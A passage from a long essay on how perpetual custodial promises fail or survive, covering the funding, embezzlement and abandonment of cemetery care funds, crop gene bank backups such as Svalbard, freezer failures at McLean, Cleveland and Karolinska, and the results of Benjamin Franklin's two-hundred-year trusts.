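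The bureau doesn't name the 21 cemeteries whose funds have held, so their success is hard to explain fully. The weakest 42 stand out less for their age than for their size and investment returns. Thirty-four of them (81%) opened before the 1955 rule, but so did 73% of all licensed cemeteries. Only six covered 100 acres or more, and as a group the 42 earned 3.23% a year, compared with 5.44% for the middle group.

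Some operators also deposited far more than required. One put aside $3,446 per grave, which yields $138 a year at 4%, about twelve times the average cost of care. The average deposit in 2016 was $329 per grave, which yields about $13, so the deposit on a typical new grave may well cover its care. However, a few very large deposits raise that average, and about 40% of cemeteries deposited only the minimum. Most of the shortfall comes from earlier sales, and cemeteries can't ask someone who bought a grave in 1950 to pay more.

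### Spending the principal

Fairlawn Burial Park in Hutchinson, Kansas, spent more than $600,000 of its trust money on day-to-day operations. The misuse came to light in 2010. The cemetery's owner obstructed the state's investigation and later went to prison for embezzlement.

Stalter's history helps explain how an owner could get away with this for a while. Kansas required care funds from 1901, but gave no official the power to inspect the books until 1968, and even then provided no money for enforcement. In 2004 officials began trying to audit two cemeteries in Lawrence and Topeka, but the Texas company that owned them didn't respond to requests for records. After four years the local governments took over both cemeteries and found that substantial sums were missing. Kansas waited until after Fairlawn to move from annual to quarterly reports and to require trustees to report separately,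 which lets officials compare the two sets of figures.

In 1995, Lincoln Memorial Park in Carson, California, failed to file its statement on the care fund. The omission helped expose the cemetery, which families caught up in a scandal at another cemetery were also urging investigators to examine. The investigators alleged that the owners had embezzled about $400,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Says Owners of Cemetery Looted Fund*. They also found coffins under two or three inches of soil, and 40 grave markers in trash bins or stacked against a wall.

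Oak Ridge Cemetery in Springfield, Illinois, where Abraham Lincoln is buried, spent principal from its care fund, though there was no evidence of fraud. The city's lawyer, Mark Cullen, told the cemetery's board that it had taken at least $200,000 out of the fund over five years and had not always deposited the required 15% of each sale. The money went to operating expenses, including payroll. The Illinois Times reported that the fund should have held at least $3.6 million and was $473,000 short. A second fund, for prepaid burials, was $439,000 short.

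Oak Ridge had a common problem for cemeteries: its income was falling while its costs continued. Income from burials had dropped from $1.4 million in 2000 to $870,000 as more people chose cremation. The cemetery had set aside 325 plots for veterans at $4,200 each but sold only one of them in five years, perhaps because veterans could be buried free at nearby Camp Butler. It still had to pay its staff, and its care fund, which held millions of dollars, was a tempting source of money.

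Fairlawn and Oak Ridge spent the money on much the same things. The owner's obstruction made the Fairlawn case criminal, but taking money for wages shrinks a fund by the same amount whether or not somebody lies about it. The city of Springfield protected the graves at Oak Ridge. Cullen said the city would be responsible for the cemetery "in perpetuity", so taxpayers stood to make up the loss.

In New York, a court can let a cemetery spend the principal of its perpetual care fund on upkeep, normally as a loan with a repayment schedule, or as a grant if the cemetery shows that it will never have the revenue to repay. This can still ruin the fund, but at least a judge knows about the withdrawal and sets its terms.

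### When the income dries up

A fund can also fall short even if it loses no principal. If a cemetery may spend only interest and dividends, its trustees have a strong reason to buy bonds, so the cemetery's budget depends on interest rates. Before the 2008 crisis, ten-year US government bonds paid more than 4%. In the following decade they sometimes paid less than 2%, or less than $2.34 a year on a $117 deposit.

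The recession also hurt sales. Stalter reports that many families who could no longer afford a $12,000 funeral with a casket and a grave paid $2,000 for a cremation and took the ashes home. Cemeteries lost sales revenue and investment income at the same time, and because the recession was national, it affected all of them together.

The industry's answer is to let cemeteries spend a fixed percentage of the fund's total value each year, so that trustees can buy shares and count the gains toward what can be spent. *Total Return Method For Perpetual Care Trusts*, a set of papers submitted to Maryland's legislature that includes Burrus's article, lists 15 states that had allowed this in some form, with California due to follow in 2021. New York treats spending up to 4% of the fund's value as prudent.

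The papers compare two ways of investing $500,000 from 2003 to 2015. A portfolio mostly of bonds, which paid out only its income, gave the cemetery $371,771 and ended at $671,935. A portfolio of 60% shares, which paid out 4% of its value each year, gave the cemetery $375,536 and ended at $859,733. The figures come partly from a subsidiary of the cemetery company SCI, which would benefit from looser rules, and the comparison starts just after a slump in share prices. The portfolio with more shares lost 31% of its value in 2008, and its payment fell 31% the next year.

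Cullen told the Oak Ridge board that a perpetual care fund shouldn't bear any market risk unless it was properly hedged, and a mayoral adviser called the board's investments gambling. Burrus thought that avoiding shares could be "catastrophic" over a century. Burrus's argument is stronger for a fund that starts out large enough, because safe bonds have historically earned too little to support most duties. But paying out a fixed percentage of the fund each year can also slowly use it up. If shares return 3.5% a year after inflation, as they have worldwide this century, a fund that pays out 4% will shrink in real terms even if it holds only shares.

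### Lincoln Memorial Park loses its owner

Lincoln Memorial Park survived the 1995 scandal but failed again 28 years later because its operator fell ill and nobody took over. The state cancelled the cemetery's licences on 8 August 2023 at the owner's request. An owner can give up the perpetual duty of care this way without giving a reason.

The Cemetery and Funeral Bureau announced in its *Lincoln Memorial Park Cemetery Update* (2023) that a "transition of care" had begun, and it expected local authorities to settle the details in the coming weeks and months. Los Angeles County replied, in a statement printed in Our Weekly's *Lincoln Memorial Park in Carson* (2023), that it was "not legally required to assume responsibility" for private cemeteries. A year later the site still had no operator, so the area's representative in the California State Assembly (2024) urged a judge to hurry. The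 committee analysis of July 2026 describes the cemetery as abandoned, and its sponsor reports vandalism, theft and desecration of graves.

Lincoln has a fund of about $971,000, with roughly $30,000 a year available to spend, according to the Cemetery and Funeral Bureau's *Lincoln Memorial Park Cemetery Frequently Asked Questions*. That is less than one full-time salary at California's minimum wage, and the law forbids spending the rest. Volunteers have been opening and closing the gates. The previous owner did not give the bureau the plot maps and burial records it asked for, so the bureau asked the county for a copy of the map. The map probably shows only plot numbers, so a family that has lost its contract may not be able to find the grave, the same trouble the IT company had with its unlabelled tapes.

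More money would not have been enough, because protecting a fund, as with Alcor's trust, doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the work. At Mount Tamalpais Cemetery in San Rafael, the bureau found that millions of dollars from the care fund had gone into inappropriate investments and personal expenses. In 2025 it revoked the licence and seized more than $50 million belonging to the funds of four cemeteries under the same owner. So most of the money may well be safe, but the cemetery has overgrown vegetation, damaged graves and almost no maintenance. Marin County received more than 200 letters about it in spring 2026.

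These cases allow a crude estimate of the annual failure rate. At least five California cemeteries out of about 190 lost their operators between 2023 and 2025, counting Lincoln and the four whose funds the bureau took over in 2025. That is nearly 0.9% a year, and at that rate only about 42% would last a century. The four evidently shared an owner, so the five losses were really two events, and those three years may have been unusually bad. The true rate could easily be half or twice as high, but it would have to be about 0.1% a year for a cemetery to have a 90% chance of lasting the century.

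### Regulators and backstops

When a California cemetery loses its licence, the state loses most of its power over the operator. The bureau can still protect the care fund and approve burials that people have already paid for, but it can't make anyone cut the grass. Losing that power makes sense for most licensed trades, since a barber who loses a licence stops cutting hair, but a closed cemetery still has bodies buried in it, as the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development notes in *SB 777* (2025).

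A court can appoint a temporary manager, if one volunteers. A county can step in after six months and recover its costs from the fund's income. But counties don't have to step in, and the Assembly committee could not tell whether any ever had. Their reluctance is understandable because a cemetery that needs rescuing usually has no plots to sell, years of overdue repairs and a fund that was too small from the start.

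In June 2025, the Marin County Board of Supervisors' *Opposition to SB 777 (Richardson)* (2025) called a proposal to make counties take over abandoned cemeteries an "unsustainable and unfunded burden." A year later, the county supported the next bill, SB 1312, because it would allow local governments to take over a cemetery but not require them to. The bill would also protect new owners from the previous owner's debts. But California's public cemetery districts objected that a city could transfer a ruined cemetery to them without asking. These districts need approval from two-thirds of voters or property owners to raise new taxes. The committee reviewing the bill proposed requiring a district's consent to any transfer.

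These objections are reasonable, but if every possible successor can refuse to take over, no one is guaranteed to care for the graves. The American Cryonics Society could move its patients because the Cryonics Institute was willing to take them.

The July 2026 version of SB 1312 would also have cemeteries report on their funds every three or five years instead of every year. That looks like a mistake, because a missing annual report helped expose Lincoln in 1995. The bill also leaves out several ideas for preventing owners from abandoning cemeteries, such as keeping them liable for unpaid property taxes if they do.

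A compulsory backstop doesn't guarantee much either. Indiana law puts township trustees in charge of thousands of old graveyards, but many trustees lack the money to restore them or don't know that they exist, according to *Indiana is home to thousands of abandoned cemeteries* (Gerber, 2026). Wyandotte County, Kansas, has 18 abandoned cemeteries with more than 80,000 graves, and neighbours help with the upkeep, according to *These 18 abandoned cemeteries in Wyandotte County* (Merchant, 2026).

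Delaware set up the Distressed Cemetery Fund in 2009 to help cemeteries that can't afford repairs. The fund receives two dollars from every death certificate, and a cemetery may apply for up to $17,500, normally no more than once a year. The Delaware Office of Auditor of Accounts' *Distressed Cemetery Fund Examination* shows that six cemeteries received $78,993 in the year to June 2024, for work such as removing trees and repairing tombstones. The office's *Distressed Cemetery Fund 2020-2023* shows that 26 cemeteries shared $179,037 over the previous four years.

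The fund helps with one-off repairs, but it can't replace an operator. Someone has to apply, so an abandoned cemetery gets nothing unless a volunteer registers it. The fund also doesn't save surpluses for bad years. In the year to June 2024 it took in $123,831 in fees and gave out 64% of that, and the remaining $44,838 went to the state's general budget.

On 21 August 2025 Delaware changed the legal requirement for auditing the fund from every year to at least once every five years. An annual audit may cost more than it saves for a fund that gives out less than $100,000 a year, but the auditors had been finding faults. In their sample of 60 deposits for the year to June 2024, 25 lacked some required paperwork, and in 13 the amount recorded didn't match the documents.

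Audits were already falling behind the yearly rule. The auditors covered the four years to June 2023 in a single report, issued in January 2025. They signed the next report in June 2026, almost two years after the end of the period it covered. Under the new rule, if an error begins at a random point in the five-year cycle, the next audit will fall due two and a half years later on average.

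## Gene banks and sample freezers: losses and backups

The people who look after seed collections have developed a routine of testing, regrowing and copying the seeds, because a crop variety can't be recovered once its last seed has died. A cemetery doesn't need such a routine, because somebody can still cut the grass and reset the stones after five years without an audit.

A gene bank stores seeds and other plant material for breeders and farmers, who may one day need a trait such as resistance to drought or a new disease.

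### How a gene bank keeps seed alive

Gene bank staff dry the seed, seal it in foil packets and freeze it at about −18°C. Drying and cooling both slow ageing. An old rule of thumb, roughly valid between 0 and 50°C, is that a seed's life doubles for every 5°C drop in temperature, and doubles again for every percentage point of moisture removed. By that rule, seeds in a room at 25°C age 32 times as fast as the same seeds at 0°C.

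Frozen seeds still die, but slowly. Every five or ten years, staff take a few seeds from each sample and count how many germinate. International standards call for regrowing a sample when its germination rate falls below 85% of the original. Staff then have to plant it, stop neighbouring varieties from pollinating it, and harvest and dry the new seed.

Regrowing samples is expensive, and it is easy to postpone because dying seeds look just like healthy ones. Suppose a gene bank must regrow each of its 17,000 samples about once every 30 years, or about 570 a year. If its budget covers only 300, nearly a third of the collection will be overdue after 20 years, though the freezers will still be running and the catalogue will still list all 17,000 samples. Delay also makes a sample harder to preserve, because a crop grown from a handful of surviving seeds has lost some of the variety's genetic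 diversity.

A short lapse in power or pay can do similar damage. Crop Trust's *Responding to Risk* gives two recent examples. Repeated nationwide power cuts threatened the cold stores of Ecuador's gene bank until an emergency grant bought it a generator. In Costa Rica, the research centre CATIE lost major donors and needed help to pay the people who tend its cacao collection.

The last part of the routine is to keep a copy somewhere else. In 2006 a typhoon filled a Philippine gene bank with mud and water and cut its power. Grist reports that the disaster ruined about 70% of the collection, including several traditional varieties that are gone for good. The gene bank now sends copies abroad, but it sent only 75 samples in February 2025, compared with 983 the year before. A researcher there blamed climate change, which makes it harder to grow the plants the gene bank wants to preserve.

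The world's gene banks hold almost six million samples. By the end of 2022, they had placed safety copies of about 41% of them elsewhere, up from 15% in 2014. These figures come from a United Nations stocktaking summarised in Crop Trust's *New FAO report checks up on the health of crop diversity conservation*, which also lists regrowing samples among the remaining problems. Despite this large rise, roughly 3.5 million samples still have no recorded copy. The number at risk is probably smaller, because many gene banks hold the same varieties by chance. But an unplanned copy is a poor backup, because neither gene bank knows that the other depends on it.

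National gene banks seem to be in the worst position. Every one reviewed in *Identifying gaps and challenges for conserving crop diversity in genebanks* fell short of standards for managing its collection. Safety copies were among their most pressing problems, and their funding fluctuated and often wasn't enough.

### Leningrad: seeds saved by starving staff

Backup copies played very little part in the most famous survival of a seed collection. By 1941 the Institute of Plant Industry in Leningrad had one of the largest seed collections in the world, which the botanist Nikolai Vavilov and his colleagues had gathered on expeditions across several continents. Stalin's police had arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in January 1943.

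German forces besieged Leningrad from September 1941 to January 1944, and hundreds of thousands of people starved. The institute's staff had tons of rice, wheat, maize, peas and nuts in the collection but didn't eat them. They locked the rooms, guarded the seeds in shifts against thieves and rats, and burned whatever they could find to keep the potatoes from freezing. Dmitri Ivanov, who looked after the rice, starved to death with thousands of packets of it around him. Nine of the staff died according to older accounts, and more than twenty according to later ones.

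Perry, drawing on cryonics, thinks custodians need a personal stake in what they guard. The starving Leningrad staff had a strong personal reason to eat the seeds, but professional pride and loyalty to the work, and perhaps to one another, seem to have held them back. Shared purpose can evidently be enough without self-interest, but one case can't show how often it is. People remember Leningrad because the collection survived, and they don't tell stories about collections that starving staff ate. The staff's loyalty also couldn't have protected the seeds from a bomb hitting the building.

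The institute's next famous scare came in peacetime, in 2010, when a Russian court cleared the way for housing on its fields at Pavlovsk, near St Petersburg. The institute grew thousands of varieties of fruits and berries there, most of which existed nowhere else. The government dropped the plan after an international campaign. The staff could hardly have prevented a lawful sale by guarding the orchard.

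### Aleppo: a collection rebuilt from copies

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept about 150,000 samples at Tel Hadya, south of Aleppo in Syria. They included wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas from the region where people first farmed those crops. ICARDA started sending copies to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a store inside a mountain in Arctic Norway, when the vault opened in 2008. ICARDA had copied roughly four fifths of the collection before the Syrian civil war stopped the work.

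The centre moved its international staff out of Syria in 2012. Syrian colleagues kept the freezers cold for a few more years but lost access to the site as armed groups took control of the area. The seeds at Tel Hadya may well have still been alive, but ICARDA could no longer test, regrow or distribute them, so in practice it had lost the collection.

In September 2015 ICARDA asked for some of its seeds back, the first withdrawal from the Svalbard vault. It took out about 38,000 samples and planted them in Lebanon and Morocco. It began returning fresh copies to the vault in 2017, and made further withdrawals that year and in 2019.

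The rebuilding took years because each box at Svalbard holds only a few hundred seeds of each variety. That is far too few to share with breeders, so ICARDA had to multiply them first, and it could plant only a limited number of plots each season. The copies saved the collection because ICARDA still existed as an organisation, with money, land in two other countries, and staff who knew how to grow each crop. The same boxes would have been much harder to use if the gene bank had lost all its staff along with its building.

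### Wad Medani: copying during a war

Sudan's national gene bank, in Wad Medani, held more than 17,000 samples before the civil war, many of them farmers' traditional varieties. In December 2023 an armed rebel group captured the city and the staff fled. Crop Trust's *Sudan’s National Genebank Begins Rebuilding as Famine Threatens* (2025) describes how the staff rushed to duplicate seed samples at another research station in Elobeid.

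By late January 2024, looters had taken the deep freezers. The Sudanese plant scientist Mohammed Elsafy, quoted in Research Professional News' *Plant gene facility faces "existential threat" from the spread of civil war*, thought the sealed foil would keep the seeds alive for several months without freezing. Staff could not return until government forces retook the city in January 2025. They found packets torn open and seeds scattered across the floor. If Elsafy was right, many of the unopened packets had also been warm for too long. Only germination tests can show which seeds are still alive.

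An emergency grant paid for solar panels to keep the freezers at Elobeid running and helped staff prepare samples for shipment to Svalbard. On 25 February 2025, over 2,000 Sudanese samples went into the vault, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Sudan making its first deposit amid the country’s ongoing civil war* (2025). That is about an eighth of the number held before the war. Sudan had also made a deposit in 2019, so the share of the collection backed up there is somewhat higher.

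ICARDA did most of its copying before it needed the copies, while the staff of Sudan's gene bank had to do much of theirs as refugees. Sudan's staff were no less committed, but they had less money, and routine copying is easy to put off in a country with more urgent problems.

Ukraine's national collection was also exposed when Russia invaded in 2022. It held about 150,000 samples in Kharkiv, close to the front, and only about 4% of them had copies at Svalbard. The Crop Trust reports that partners have since helped Ukraine's National Academy of Agrarian Sciences open a Duplicate Centre. A second site in the same country protects against a missile or a fire at the first, but less against occupation or the collapse of the power grid, which could affect both.

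### Who pays for the vault in the Arctic

The Norwegian government owns the Svalbard vault and paid to build it. The Ministry of Agriculture and Food is responsible for its management, security and funding, and Statsbygg, a state property agency, maintains the building. NordGen, the Nordic countries' joint gene bank, handles the seeds. The Crop Trust, an international organisation that funds gene banks, supports the work. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Celebration Meets Urgency at Latest Seed Vault Opening in Svalbard* (2025) reports that the vault held over 1.3 million samples by October 2025. That is more than a fifth of the number in the world's gene banks.

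Storage is free. Depositors keep ownership of their seeds, and nobody else may open the boxes or take them out. This rule makes it easier for countries to send seeds abroad, because they aren't giving them to Norway. Even so, some institutions took a long time to join. The Philippine Rice Research Institute made its first deposit that October, after 40 years without copies outside the country.

The rule also prevents NordGen from opening a depositor's box to test the seeds, so each depositor has to test its own stock at home and send replacements when the old seeds weaken. NordGen has set up a 100-year germination experiment with separate seeds, which should give depositors some idea of how long theirs will last. If a depositor closed for good, its boxes would belong to an institution that no longer existed, and somebody would presumably have to identify its legal successor before planting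 anything.

Svalbard can't store every crop either. Cacao, mango and avocado seeds die when dried and frozen. Growers propagate bananas, cassava and most potatoes from cuttings or tubers, because plants grown from seed don't match the parent. Gene banks keep these crops as living plants in fields, as tissue in test tubes, or as frozen shoot tips in liquid nitrogen. All three methods take more labour than keeping a packet of wheat seed frozen, so crops that can't be stored in the vault, such as CATIE's cacao trees, are also the first to suffer when a gene bank can't pay its staff.

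The building needed repairs within a decade. Its designers relied on permafrost as a natural second line of defence, but in October 2016 warm weather and heavy rain sent water into the entrance tunnel. The water froze before reaching the seeds. Norway then rebuilt the tunnel and improved the drainage, which cost more than the original construction. Norway's government could easily pay because it is rich and has an interest in the vault's reputation, but few of the depositors could have done so.

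The vault is meant to last far longer than the legal agreement behind it. According to NordGen, the agreement between the ministry, NordGen and the Crop Trust took effect on 1 July 2017 and runs for ten years, so the partners have to renew or replace it by mid-2027, and they very probably will. The fixed term at least forces each partner to review the agreement once a decade, which is more scrutiny than most perpetual promises get.

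The Crop Trust also runs an endowment to support the most important gene banks. It once estimated that they needed about $34 million a year, which would take a fund of $850 million at a 4% return. In the early 2020s the fund had roughly $300 million, enough to pay about $12 million a year at that rate. Even $850 million would be enough only if costs never rose faster than prices. If they rose 1% a year faster than prices, the fund would need $1.13 billion.

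An endowment pays out slowly, so it isn't much help to a gene bank whose power has just failed. In June 2021 the Crop Trust and the secretariat of the international treaty on crop diversity created an Emergency Reserve to make quick grants. It has received more than 30 requests from 27 countries, totaling just over $2.3 million, or about $75,000 each on average. A generator or a few months' wages can evidently save a collection that took decades to assemble. The applicants are public institutions that look after part of the world's food supply, and many couldn't raise that much money in their own countries.

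### Three failures with money available

Three rich hospitals and universities each failed to keep a freezer cold, so a shortage of money is not the whole problem.

| Institution | What was lost | How long it went unrepaired | What happened to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLean Hospital, 2012 | 147 human brains | About three days | Two alarms stayed silent |
| University Hospitals, Cleveland, 2018 | Over 4,000 eggs and embryos | Overnight, after weeks of trouble with the tank | The remote alarm was off, and a local alarm sounded in an empty laboratory |
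| Karolinska Institute, 2023 | About 47,100 research samples | Five days | Alarms reached people, but nobody fixed the fault |

### McLean Hospital

The Harvard Brain Tissue Resource Center, at McLean Hospital near Boston, keeps donated brains for research. On 31 May 2012 its assistant director opened a freezer whose display read −79°C and found it was 7°C inside. Campus Safety's *Foul Play Not Ruled Out in Brain Bank Freezer Malfunction* dates the breakdown to about three days earlier. Staff checked the freezer's alarm systems twice a day, so they must have made about six checks while it was warming and found nothing wrong.

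Weintraub's *Freezer failure cited in loss of McLean tissue samples* reports that an independent analysis blamed the freezer's digital controls. According to BioSpace's *Rare Brain Samples Lost in Freezer Failure, Mclean Hospital Reveals*, the two alarms were on separate circuits, but that only protects against a wiring fault, and doesn't help if both alarms rely on the same wrong temperature. Baker and colleagues showed how much regular checks can improve the odds for a pair of disks, but their calculation assumes that a check finds the damage. A cheap thermometer inside the freezer, with its own display, would probably have helped more than another alarm.

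Bad timing made the loss worse. Fifty-four of the samples belonged to the Autism Tissue Program, the largest collection of its kind, and made up a third of it. The centre normally spread them over several freezers to guard against this kind of accident, but it had temporarily put them together for a research project when the accident happened, as The Transmitter's *Loss of autism brain samples highlights need for donations* explains.

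Luckily, the centre had earlier split 32 of the 54 brains and kept half of each in formalin, a preserving fluid that needs no refrigeration. Researchers could still use those halves to study anatomy, though not the activity of genes or proteins. A backup of a different kind is usually less useful than an exact copy, but it is less likely to fail for the same reason as the original.

The centre's director, Francine Benes, thought it might replace the tissue within five years, although the collection had taken nearly twenty to build. A neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins told the Boston Globe that the damage could set autism research back by ten years. In May 2013 researchers announced a network of four sites for collecting brains (Tanner, 2013). They had been planning it before the freezer failed.

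### The Cleveland fertility clinic

At the University Hospitals fertility clinic outside Cleveland, the mechanism that topped up one tank's liquid nitrogen had been faulty for weeks, so staff were filling the tank by hand. They planned to move its contents to a spare tank so that it could be repaired, and were "about a day or so out" when the temperature rose on the night of Saturday 3 March 2018, according to WKNO's *Ohio Fertility Clinic Says 4,000 Eggs And Embryos Destroyed When Freezer Failed* (2018).

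Nobody works in the laboratory on Saturday nights. A remote alarm should have alerted an employee at home, but someone had switched it off, and the hospital didn't know who or when. CBS News' *Fertility Clinic* reports that about 950 patients lost eggs or embryos. The hospital first estimated that 2,000 eggs and embryos had been destroyed, half the real number.

The state health department found that the hospital had failed to inspect the tank, ignored alarms and filled the tank improperly, according to WCBE's *ODH Report Finds Fault With University Hospitals Over Embryo Storage Tank Malfunction* (2018). The tank's manufacturer said its equipment had worked. In 2021 the laboratory's former director, Andrew Bhatnager, said that he had warned administrators for 18 months about too few staff and too many unqualified ones, and that workers had ignored his instruction to move the embryos before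 the maintenance. The hospital's lawyers called his statements "salacious, misleading and untrue", according to Seewer's *Lab director blames hospital for fertility clinic failure* (2021). Bhatnager was a defendant and had reason to shift the blame, but his account of the filling matches the state's.

These patients were far better placed than most beneficiaries of a custodial promise, because they were alive, cared enormously about what was in the tank, and could sue. The hospital initially faced 70 lawsuits. None of this protected the embryos, because a patient has no way to know on a Saturday night that somebody has switched off an alarm. The threat of a lawsuit gives a custodian a general reason to be careful, but the person on duty may still not know which switch to check.

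The lawsuits also made it harder for other clinics to learn from the case, because the hospital settled privately with hundreds of couples and judges sealed many of the documents. The changes University Hospitals made afterwards are public, however. It bought four new tanks and ordered weekly audits, according to News 5 Cleveland. Its remote alarm now alerts up to five people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland fertility clinic’s 2018 loss of thousands of eggs, embryos*.

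A second clinic, in San Francisco, had a large tank failure on the same weekend, with no known connection to the first. Storage tanks had rarely failed before, and that reliability may itself contribute to failures. *Comprehensive assessment of cryogenic storage risk and quality management concerns*, a set of guidelines for fertility laboratories, cites anecdotal reports that most earlier failures came from complacency and people forgetting to refill or repair the tanks.

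### The Karolinska Institute

The Karolinska Institute, a Swedish medical university, published its own inquiry into the freezer failure of December 2023. *Investigation into the Neo freezer malfunction* (Asplund and Håkansson, 2024) gives a timeline almost to the minute.

On the morning of Friday 22 December, an outside technician replaced an oxygen sensor in the freezer room of a building called Neo. The work set off the low-oxygen alarm, which automatically closed the valve on the main nitrogen tank, a safeguard because leaking nitrogen can suffocate people. The technician phoned the building's service team to say the job was finished and they could reset the alarm. Nobody reset it, so the valve stayed shut.

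The control computer had texted the service team at 12:36, but they ignored the message because they knew about the maintenance. At 21:33 the nightly refill failed, and the system began emailing and texting the research groups. The next morning, members of one group saw the alarm on their freezer, and their leader reported it through the university's electronic fault system, two days before Christmas. On 24 December, members of another group saw the alarm on theirs and told their leader. Nobody acted until the afternoon of 27 December, when researchers who had come for some cells noticed that most of the freezers were sounding alarms. Their leader phoned the service team, who cleared the alarm at 17:40, and the nitrogen started flowing again.

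Sixteen of the 19 freezers had warmed up. The tanks could go four days without new nitrogen, according to Dawn, but they had gone five. The repair only required resetting an alarm, so a phone call to the right person on the 23rd or 24th would probably have saved most of the samples.

The service team had also reportedly reduced the safety margin by lowering the minimum nitrogen level in the freezers from 26 centimetres to 10. Three freezers stayed cold because they had larger tanks, and one of those also had a fault that made it overfill, which would have counted as waste in an efficiency review.

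The same thing had happened 22 months before the samples were lost. In February 2022 the service team tested the oxygen alarm, and the test cut off the nitrogen. Researchers noticed the next day, and somebody restored the supply in time. The building's steering group never discussed it. People at Neo seem to have concluded mainly, from this and other alarms, that alarms there were usually false.

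Much of the trouble began when the project manager responsible for moving the freezers and installing independent thermometers left in the middle of the move to Neo in 2018, and the university didn't appoint a replacement. Nobody installed the thermometers. The handover was largely oral, some documents probably disappeared with departing staff, and people later disagreed about who was responsible for what. The university called the room a "freezer hotel", meaning that each research group looked after its own freezer, but all the freezers depended on one valve that no single group was responsible for.

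The outside reviewers Beskow, Wutte and colleagues (2024), in *Extern rapport fryshaveri Neo*, agreed with the inquiry but were blunter, calling the case a "system failure". They noted that Neo had no on-call service, although other Karolinska buildings with similar freezers did. They also learned that the state's insurance agency would pay nothing because the university hadn't met the agency's requirements. The agency had given the same answer after earlier incidents.

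The university set aside 30 million kronor (about $2.9 million at the time) over three years to help researchers rebuild their collections, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Decision on compensation for the freezer failure* (2024). That was more than all the gene banks together had requested from the Emergency Reserve, and far more than an on-call technician over Christmas would have cost. Sweden's health inspectorate was satisfied with the university's plan and closed its case in October 2024, according to Karolinska Institutet's *IVO's supervisory case in connection with the freezer failure in Neo closed* (2024).

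Other Swedish sample collections already had some of the missing protection. Several university hospitals keep empty freezers running so that staff can move samples into them when another freezer fails, according to Universitetsläraren's *After the KI freezer failure* (2024). At a Gothenburg hospital, alarms go to the security team during working hours and to an on-call team at other times. The head of the collection also has a separate alarm that shows the temperature in each freezer.

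## Benjamin Franklin's two-hundred-year trusts

The Karolinska samples thawed in five days because nobody reset an alarm. The trusts Benjamin Franklin left to Boston and Philadelphia ran into trouble much more slowly. The money lasted two centuries, but the kind of borrower Franklin had in mind was disappearing within fifty years.

Franklin died on 17 April 1790, leaving £1,000 each to Boston, his birthplace, and Philadelphia, where he had made his fortune. Two friends had once lent him the money to set up as a printer, and he wanted to do the same for others. Each city was to lend the money to young tradesmen at 5% interest. After 100 years it would spend about three quarters of the fund on public works and go on lending the rest. After 200 years the trust would end, and the city and its state would share what was left.

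Franklin got the idea for his trusts from a parody. DeLeon (1993), in *Divvying Up Ben*, recounts that a French mathematician wrote about a character modelled on Franklin who left a small sum to gather interest for 500 years. Franklin wrote back to thank him for the idea.

Vierling (1923), in *The Franklin Trust*, reprints the detailed terms. A borrower had to be married, be under 25 and have served an apprenticeship in the city. He could borrow between £15 and £60, and two respectable citizens had to guarantee the loan. Each year he repaid a tenth of the principal with the interest, and the managers lent the money out again. In Boston the managers were the selectmen, who ran the town, and the ministers of its oldest Episcopalian, Congregational and Presbyterian churches. Franklin expected the managers to work without pay.

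### Franklin's sum

At 5% compound interest, money grows about 131-fold in a century:

£1,000 × 1.05^100 ≈ £131,500.

Franklin rounded this to £131,000. The city would spend £100,000 of it, and the remaining £31,000 would grow by the same factor over the second century:

£31,000 × 131 = £4,061,000.

Of this, £1,061,000 would go to the city and £3 million to the state.

The arithmetic is correct, but a fund that lends at 5% grows at 5% only if every pound is always on loan, every borrower repays on time and nobody charges for running it. If a tenth of the money had sat idle, the fund would have grown at 4.5% and reached only about £82,000 in the first century.

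### What the cities ended up with

Boston received $4,444.44 for its £1,000, and the table converts Franklin's forecasts at the same rate.

| | Franklin's forecast | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $4,444 | $4,444 | $4,444 |
| After 100 years | $582,000 | $391,000 | About $100,000 |
| After 200 years | $18.0 million | $4.6 million | $2.3 million |

Boston therefore reached 67% of the forecast after one century and 26% after two, while Philadelphia reached about 17% and then 13%. Philadelphia's centenary figure is rough because reports from around 1890 range from about $73,000 to $114,000. Carosa (2017), in *Ben Franklin Trusts*, puts Boston at 66% of its final target, but that calculation seems to convert Franklin's pounds at a 1990 exchange rate, which makes the target far too small.

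Small differences in growth had large effects. Boston's fund grew by about 4.6% a year in its first century instead of the 5% Franklin assumed, which left it a third below the total he expected. Because the second century began with this smaller sum, even steady 5% growth from then on would have produced only about $12 million.

### Unpaid loans and idle money

The two funds were almost level in the 1830s. Appalachian State University's *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times* reproduces an April 1837 report by a Philadelphia council committee and a December 1836 letter from Boston's treasurer, William Minot. Boston had about $24,300. Philadelphia had at most $23,600, even if every borrower repaid. According to the committee, steady compounding would have produced almost $40,000 by then.

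Philadelphia had not collected its debts. Of the 112 people who held its money, 19 had never paid any principal or interest, though the loans were up to 34 years old. Fifty-eight of the bonds may have been too old to enforce in court. Boston pursued its borrowers harder, but guarantors still had to repay all or part of at least 50 of the 91 loans made after July 1811. Minot admitted that until about twenty years earlier nobody had taken great care to make the fund grow.

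The cities then invested differently. Boston had begun placing its spare money with the Massachusetts Hospital Life Insurance Company in 1827, at about 5⅓% a year. From 1836 to 1891 its fund grew by about 5.2% a year, slightly faster than Franklin had assumed, so all of Boston's first-century shortfall dates from the careless early decades. Philadelphia's fund grew by roughly 3% a year over the same period. In 1838 John Thomason, whose committee had written the critical report, bought stock in the city's gas works with Franklin's money. In *Follow the Money*, a review of Michael Meyer's book on the bequests, Smith blames this purchase for turning the fund into a tool of patronage and slowing its growth.

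Boston's fund grew in the nineteenth century by giving up on Franklin's borrowers. It is usually held up as the well-run fund, which is fair for that period if growth is the measure. Bruce Yenawine, a historian who spent years studying the two trusts, described the insurance company to DeLeon as "a savings company for the rich" and thought Philadelphia's loans to individuals were closer to what Franklin wanted.

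In the second century, Philadelphia's fund grew faster than Boston's, reversing the pattern of the first. After paying out the centenary money, Philadelphia had about $39,000 left in 1907, which grew by nearly 5% a year, while Boston's remainder grew by about 4%. Boston's fund was still five times as large as Philadelphia's in 1951, but only twice as large when the trusts ended. The gap probably narrowed because Philadelphia was lending mostly for home mortgages, while Boston had begun lending to students at 2%. Between 1959 and 1991 Boston's fund almost tripled in dollars, but consumer prices more than quadrupled, so it lost over a third of its purchasing power. Franklin had wanted the same money to provide low-interest loans and grow rapidly, but the managers could favour one goal only at the expense of the other.

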